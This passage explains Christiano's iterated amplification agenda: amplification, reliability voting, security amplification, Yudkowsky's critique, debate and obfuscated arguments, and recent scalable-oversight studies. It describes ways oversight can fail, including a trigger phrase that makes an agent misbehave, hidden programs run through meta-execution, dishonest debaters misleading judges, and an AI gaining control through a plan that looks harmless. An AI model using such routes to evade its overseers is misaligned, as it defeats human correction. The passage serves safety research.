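Such a group can in principle carry out any algorithm, so if it fails at a task, it must be because people working in short stints couldn't come up with the right procedure. Stuhlmüller was relatively optimistic about causal reasoning, but found it much less clear how the group would solve a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who gets that far has built up concepts over weeks, and the group would have to write them all down. He also explained why partial automation isn't enough.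 If a task takes an exponentially large number of steps, machines that handle 90% of them still leave far too many for people, so a model has to learn to replace whole branches of the tree.

### The missing pieces

The fourth part covers reward learning, robustness and deliberation, which Christiano had identified as the central research areas. "The reward engineering problem" addresses reward learning, "Learning with catastrophes" addresses robustness, and "Capability amplification" addresses deliberation.

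*Capability amplification* (2019) has the most precise definitions. The task is to use a policy A (a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does) to implement a better policy A⁺, given far more time. In Christiano's example, A can't answer whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water. But it can answer how to measure solubility and how much of each dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams of salt, 2 kilograms of sugar). A person who asks A these questions can work out that sugar is about six times as soluble.

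A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺, the amplified version of A, is at least as good as C, or if a chain of policies leads from A to C in which each is no better than the amplified version of the one before. An obstruction divides all policies into a lower and an upper group, where amplifying a policy from the lower group never produces one as good as any in the upper group. Christiano wanted researchers to look for amplification methods and obstructions until they had a method and an obstruction showing that no other method could go further. One commenter objected that a worse policy may amplify better than a good one, so a chain may exist without anyone knowing which policies to put in it.

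General relativity is a possible obstruction. A commenter asked what HCH could do with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day each, and Christiano guessed that it might get from no calculus to general relativity. That tree contains about 1.1 billion people, who together think for about three million years. The commenter was doubtful, since one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. Christiano describes the same difficulty in *Capability amplification*. If nobody in the tree can understand the theory in a day, the understanding has to be spread across many people, who must somehow still write correct sentences about it.

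Reliability amplification, in the fifth part, is a response to the compounding errors that threaten the inductive argument. If an agent has a 1% chance of behaving adversarially, a team that needs ten good decisions from it fails almost 10% of the time. Christiano proposes having three agents discuss each decision, make one proposal each, and vote. Two or more agents are bad only about 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is bad about 3% of the time, and if the group picked a proposal at random, the total failure rate would still be about 1%. So the vote helps only if the two good agents can recognise good proposals better than chance. If they always can, the team fails about 0.3% of the time, less often than the original single agent.

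Engineers already use majority votes to protect computers from faults, but a computation usually has one correct result, so the working machines agree. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random, voting leaves the failure rate at 1% unless agents with different good answers can agree on one. Voting also offers little protection if the bad agent is much smarter than the others. Christiano wrote that if reliability amplification doesn't work well, cascading failures "could well be a fatal problem".

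Voting doesn't help either if every copy fails on the same input. Security amplification is meant for this case. Christiano's follow-up *universality and security amplification* defines it as combining many corrigible agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. For example, an agent might misbehave whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, the method Christiano suggests, no copy has to read a whole message. One copy sees a single word and answers questions about it, while another reasons about "the sentence with this list of words" without reading them. An attacker would have to get the group to generate the phrase, which is harder, especially if the copies vary their wording at random. An unreasonably persuasive argument is more difficult to defend against, because the group has to evaluate it at some point. In a later note, Christiano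 still found the basic approach plausible but wrote that meta-execution couldn't work on its own.

### Where to start

Christiano tells readers not to expect a "big reveal". After the first part, each post should stand on its own as an answer to a basic question that the previous posts raise. Readers who find the first part uninteresting may skip it, but he warns that if later parts seem uninteresting too, "it's probably not going to get any better". Some may prefer to start with the scheme in part three, go back when they get lost, and read the first two parts afterwards. People who already understand the method can browse parts four and five for details they don't know. The posts contain many links, but Christiano designed the sequence to make sense without following them.

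It also helps to know when Christiano wrote each post, because the sequence isn't chronological. "The Steering Problem" is an abridged document from 2014, and the text on HCH dates from January 2016. "Reliability amplification" followed in October 2016 and "An unaligned benchmark" in March 2018. The older posts sometimes say "AI control" where later ones say "alignment". The change from "benign" to "corrigible" is more confusing. In "Corrigibility", from June 2017, Christiano writes that he should have been arguing for corrigibility instead of benignity in his work on amplification. Someone reading in order reaches this correction before "Benign model-free RL", which he had written three months earlier.

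## The caveats about the agenda's prospects and how they have held up

In the preface, Christiano calls iterated amplification preliminary, "a research program rather than a worked out solution", but also "the most concrete existing framework for aligning powerful ML with human interests". These claims are compatible because a procedure with large gaps can still be more concrete than its rivals. He also told AI Impacts that even if the method isn't the answer, it probably shares subproblems with whatever matters later.

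Christiano is gloomier in a later post in the sequence, *Capability amplification*. He ends it by writing that amplification looks less tractable than the other problems he has described and is probably a poor choice for ML researchers interested in alignment, though it might suit people with a philosophical bent. One reader was very surprised, since the rest of the sequence had made amplification look excellent to work on. Christiano explained that amplification may isolate the main philosophical difficulties of alignment. People might already have good enough solutions to those difficulties, or amplification might turn out to be the original problem restated.

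Two things should make amplification easier than alignment as a whole. The designer starts from a policy only slightly weaker than the one they want, and can take a day to improve on something that runs in a second. Shah commented that the weaker policy is no help by itself, because anyone who could efficiently amplify any weak policy could start from a random neural network and solve everything. The extra time seemed more promising to him, and he was fairly optimistic that a person thinking for long enough could reach what we now call superhuman performance. But amplification doesn't give one person a long time. Under some simple assumptions, repeated amplification converges on a fixed policy, very similar to HCH, that consists entirely of single days of human work. Once it has converged, more rounds won't add abilities that this policy lacks.

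### Yudkowsky's critique

In May 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long critique of amplification, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. It starts by noting that aligned parts don't automatically make an aligned whole, which Christiano accepted. Yudkowsky borrowed the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for handling symbols, and the room as a whole converses in Chinese. The person can't use the room to order the dinner they want. Similarly, kind people could operate a huge machine by passing messages, but their kindness wouldn't affect what the machine did if none of them could tell what it was doing.

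Christiano replied that his argument didn't depend on the parts being aligned. In his view, misalignment comes from specific kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever scores highest. He wanted to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation and combine them in ways that don't introduce any.

Yudkowsky also doubted that such short-lived workers could think deeply, for much the same reason that general relativity is a possible obstruction. His example was Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. Workers who can learn algebra in their one day, but not calculus, might invent this method by blindly carrying out the steps of a cleverer program. But then the thinking would happen in that program, and the workers' good intentions wouldn't carry over to it. Christiano agreed that a team that implements unaligned optimisation is "back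 to square one". He thought their real disagreement was about how far thinking can be broken into small pieces, and hoped to settle it by testing simple tasks on which their intuitions differed.

Yudkowsky also worried about errors in imitation. It is easy to check that a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out radio signals. An exact imitation of a good person would avoid this problem, but Yudkowsky thought that an AI capable of one would already be a superintelligence, and that an inexact imitation could contain anything its inspectors can't detect. The method also copies these copies, so if D is the amount of imperfection allowed, the first AI is a D-imitation of a person and the next is a D-imitation of a team of D-imitations. Yudkowsky wanted a reason to believe that people's goodness survives both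 steps.

Christiano didn't expect exact imitation either. He relied on an overseer with insight into how the agent reaches its decisions, and on training that prevents the worst failures. He thought that with both, an imitation could be a lot dumber than the original and still be safe, because its mistakes would make it less competent but not less aligned. That answers the worry about compounding only if both safeguards work. He said that if someone convinced him either safeguard was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

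Yudkowsky concluded that the method couldn't produce an aligned AGI unless one already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, because people rarely addressed even one real difficulty directly. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties Yudkowsky raised were legitimate, but replied that most of the core ones would also apply to MIRI's more theoretical research. That is an argument for choosing his approach over MIRI's, but it doesn't make either more likely to succeed.

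### The prize for probable problems

Christiano had asked for criticism of this kind on 8 March 2018, when he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, with a deadline of 20 April. He already knew of many possible problems, so he was most interested in entries that considered the natural fixes and showed why they fail. Wei Dai won $5,000 for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces, Eric Langlois won $3,000 for a doubt about security amplification, and William Saunders won $2,000 for explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic.

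Breaking a task into small pieces can make the result worse, and translation shows this most clearly. A good translator draws on years of exposure to a language and can't put most of that knowledge into words, so copies that each see only one word, as in meta-execution, will translate a sentence worse. One commenter concluded that the method couldn't both be aligned and match the best systems, because breaking tasks down far enough to make it aligned would also make it less capable. Christiano answered that he was only trying to match particular RL techniques, and that learning from people who might be a source of harmful behaviour was a separate problem. The commenter found that distinction hard to draw, since a powerful RL agent could eventually learn to use any technique.

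Langlois argued that a team can misbehave even when no member reads anything harmful. Meta-execution is flexible enough to run any computer program, so an attacker could write a message that leads the team to carry out a program hidden in it, one harmless step at a time. Hackers already do something similar when they string together harmless fragments of a victim's own software. Saunders added that hiding most of the message from each member could make the attack harder to notice. Langlois mainly couldn't see how the method helped with alignment more than other designs would, and he didn't claim to have found a fatal flaw.

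Another commenter pointed out that early agents handle simple questions, and nobody can yet collect examples of the different questions that improved agents will face. Christiano agreed that he needed a guarantee covering inputs he couldn't sample, and wrote that this might be "the diciest part of the scheme". He hoped an agent would keep treating its guesses about people's wishes as provisional, and so avoid irreversible mistakes on unfamiliar questions.

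He also said that the overhead of alignment, as a share of the total, should shrink towards zero as AI became more complex. A constant 100% overhead relative to unaligned AI wouldn't have doomed the approach, but an argument that it was unavoidable would have been a serious enough objection to qualify for the prize.

### Christiano's later answer

Some time after March 2021, a reader commented on the preface to ask whether anyone was still pursuing iterated amplification. Christiano replied that it was still a plausible way to train superhuman ML systems, but that nobody had fully worked it out and the existing versions were all unsatisfactory in some way. He named two limits, and had discussed some of these issues before 2018 without knowing whether they required small adjustments or a different algorithm.

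One limit is inaccessible information, which a model has but its overseers can neither check nor work out from things they can check. For example, trainers can compare a model's predictions of what Alice will say with her actual words. To predict her well, the model may also have to infer what she thinks, but the trainers can't tell whether it is reporting her thoughts or what she would claim to think. Asking subquestions doesn't help if the information comes from faint patterns in millions of conversations and nobody can put those patterns into words. An unaligned competitor could still act on that information, which would make it more capable than the amplified system.

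The other limit came from work on debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a human judge. A debate follows a single path through a tree of subquestions, and researchers hoped this would let the judge settle questions whose full tree is far too large to examine. In December 2020 Beth Barnes described how obfuscated arguments can prevent this. For example, if a large number N is the product of two different primes, a quick test can show that N isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime, divides the numbers up to √N into ten ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only guess which range to challenge, and the dishonest one then divides that range into ten again. After six rounds, the honest debater has a one in a million chance of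 having guessed correctly every time.

Christiano concluded that an amplification tree can still be arbitrarily large compared with the overseer, but that the models' capability limits its size. A model can replace a branch only if it can answer the question at the top of that branch. If no model can find the false statement among ten plausible ones, adding more levels to the tree won't reveal it.

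These limits led Christiano and his collaborators to imitative generalisation, which Barnes described in January 2021. Suppose a city knows how many people use its existing lines, described by inputs x_i with passenger counts y_i, and wants forecasts for a very different network. A neural network trained on the old lines might extrapolate in ways that nobody can inspect. Imitative generalisation instead searches for a set of notes z that people find plausible and that help them predict the known cases:

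z* = argmax_z [log P(z) + Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, z)].

Both probabilities come from human judgement. The notes might describe how much changing trains deters passengers. People then use the notes to make forecasts for the new network, and the model learns from their forecasts. This lets people use what the computer found in the data without discovering it themselves. For realistic problems the notes could be far too long to read, so people would need amplification or debate to consult them. Christiano saw the method as a continuation of iterated amplification, with very similar assumptions and the same HCH limit. It didn't handle every case either, and by then he was looking for the hardest cases.

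He contrasted both methods with recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues had proposed in 2018. It also uses AI assistants to help people evaluate a more capable AI, but people can wait and judge the results. If an AI proposes a timetable that nobody understands, a city can run it for six months and see whether journeys improve. This lets the AI use insights that its overseers lack, which gets around some of the limits of amplification. The danger is a plan that looks harmless in advance and gives the AI control before anyone evaluates the results. Christiano thought it quite plausible that this would happen only long after AI had fundamentally changed the world. He didn't want his research to depend on that, though he called this a choice of method and said that most people care more about whether an algorithm works in practice.

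The reader had asked about a "paradigm", but Christiano preferred to call all of these "training strategies". He saw the paradigm as the procedure that produced them, which is to propose a strategy that seems to avoid catastrophe in every case found so far and then look for a case where it fails. By that standard, the procedure worked as intended when he found limits in iterated amplification. Those limits do mean that the preface's phrase "most concrete existing framework" describes only the situation in 2018, since Christiano had moved on to other strategies within about three years.

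### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tested parts of the idea on people, but hardly the whole. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) lists iterative amplification among the techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. In the paper's own study, mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, people checked the facts in AI-written sentences. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged the sentences on which the AI had low confidence, and to 91.3% when those people also saw the AI's search results and quotations. Also showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. In amplification the person mostly receives answers, which this study suggests is riskier than receiving evidence.

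Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested decomposition more directly in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each question into subtasks, answered them, and flagged any answer with confidence below 0.8. People answered the flagged subtasks, and the model combined the answers into a final one. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that require searching, 25 on questions about long texts, and 18 on very hard academic questions. It didn't rise on any of the three datasets about detecting deception.

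Xu and colleagues suspect that the model split the conversation by topic and overlooked whether anyone in it was being deceptive. For example, a model judging whether a negotiator is lying might ask separately about price, quality and delivery without asking whether the negotiator is honest. In Shen and colleagues' work, ethical constraints were lost between narrow subtasks in much the same way. The zeros are weak evidence on their own, because Xu and colleagues tried delegation only on the questions where the model was least confident, about ten from each deception dataset. The roles also differ from those in Christiano's scheme, because here the model chose the subquestions from the start.

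A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), tried to fix this by having the model state the overall goal and explain how each subtask served it. Across 3,957 questions, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time on their own and 64.5% of the time with delegation. But with delegation, people corrected fewer of the model's mistakes. Gemini got about 37 of every 100 questions wrong. People on their own were right on 13 of those, and people with delegated subtasks were right on 8. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9% with delegation.

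Part of the reason may be that the model left people little to do. On one dataset it filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish what caused the change. Still, the result bears on Christiano's hope about teams, because a person who leads a team of copies has to notice when the copies are wrong, and a team can get worse at that even while its average score rises.

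There has been some theoretical progress on obfuscated arguments. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate, in which one AI divides a claim into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. The second AI no longer has to find the flaw. In the example of N, it could give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, and an opponent who doesn't know where the factor lies can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) describe this work as analyzing the conditions under which such protocols stay sound despite obfuscated arguments. It is a partial answer, since those conditions have to hold for the arguments people care about.

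In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say they know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Laboratories may use them without publishing that they do, and the answer also depends on what counts as scalable oversight. Jain and colleagues also class Constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback based on written principles, as a form of amplified oversight, and Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution. Constitutional AI is much simpler than Christiano's loop of teams and successors.

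Bodkin and colleagues worry more about the volume of AI output than its difficulty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and one OpenAI researcher says staff now have little choice but to ask another copy of the model to read the first one's output. As in amplification, copies of the model help a person oversee it, but the person may no longer understand enough to judge the copies' answers. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of research must explain it without AI help, and stop developing it if they can't.
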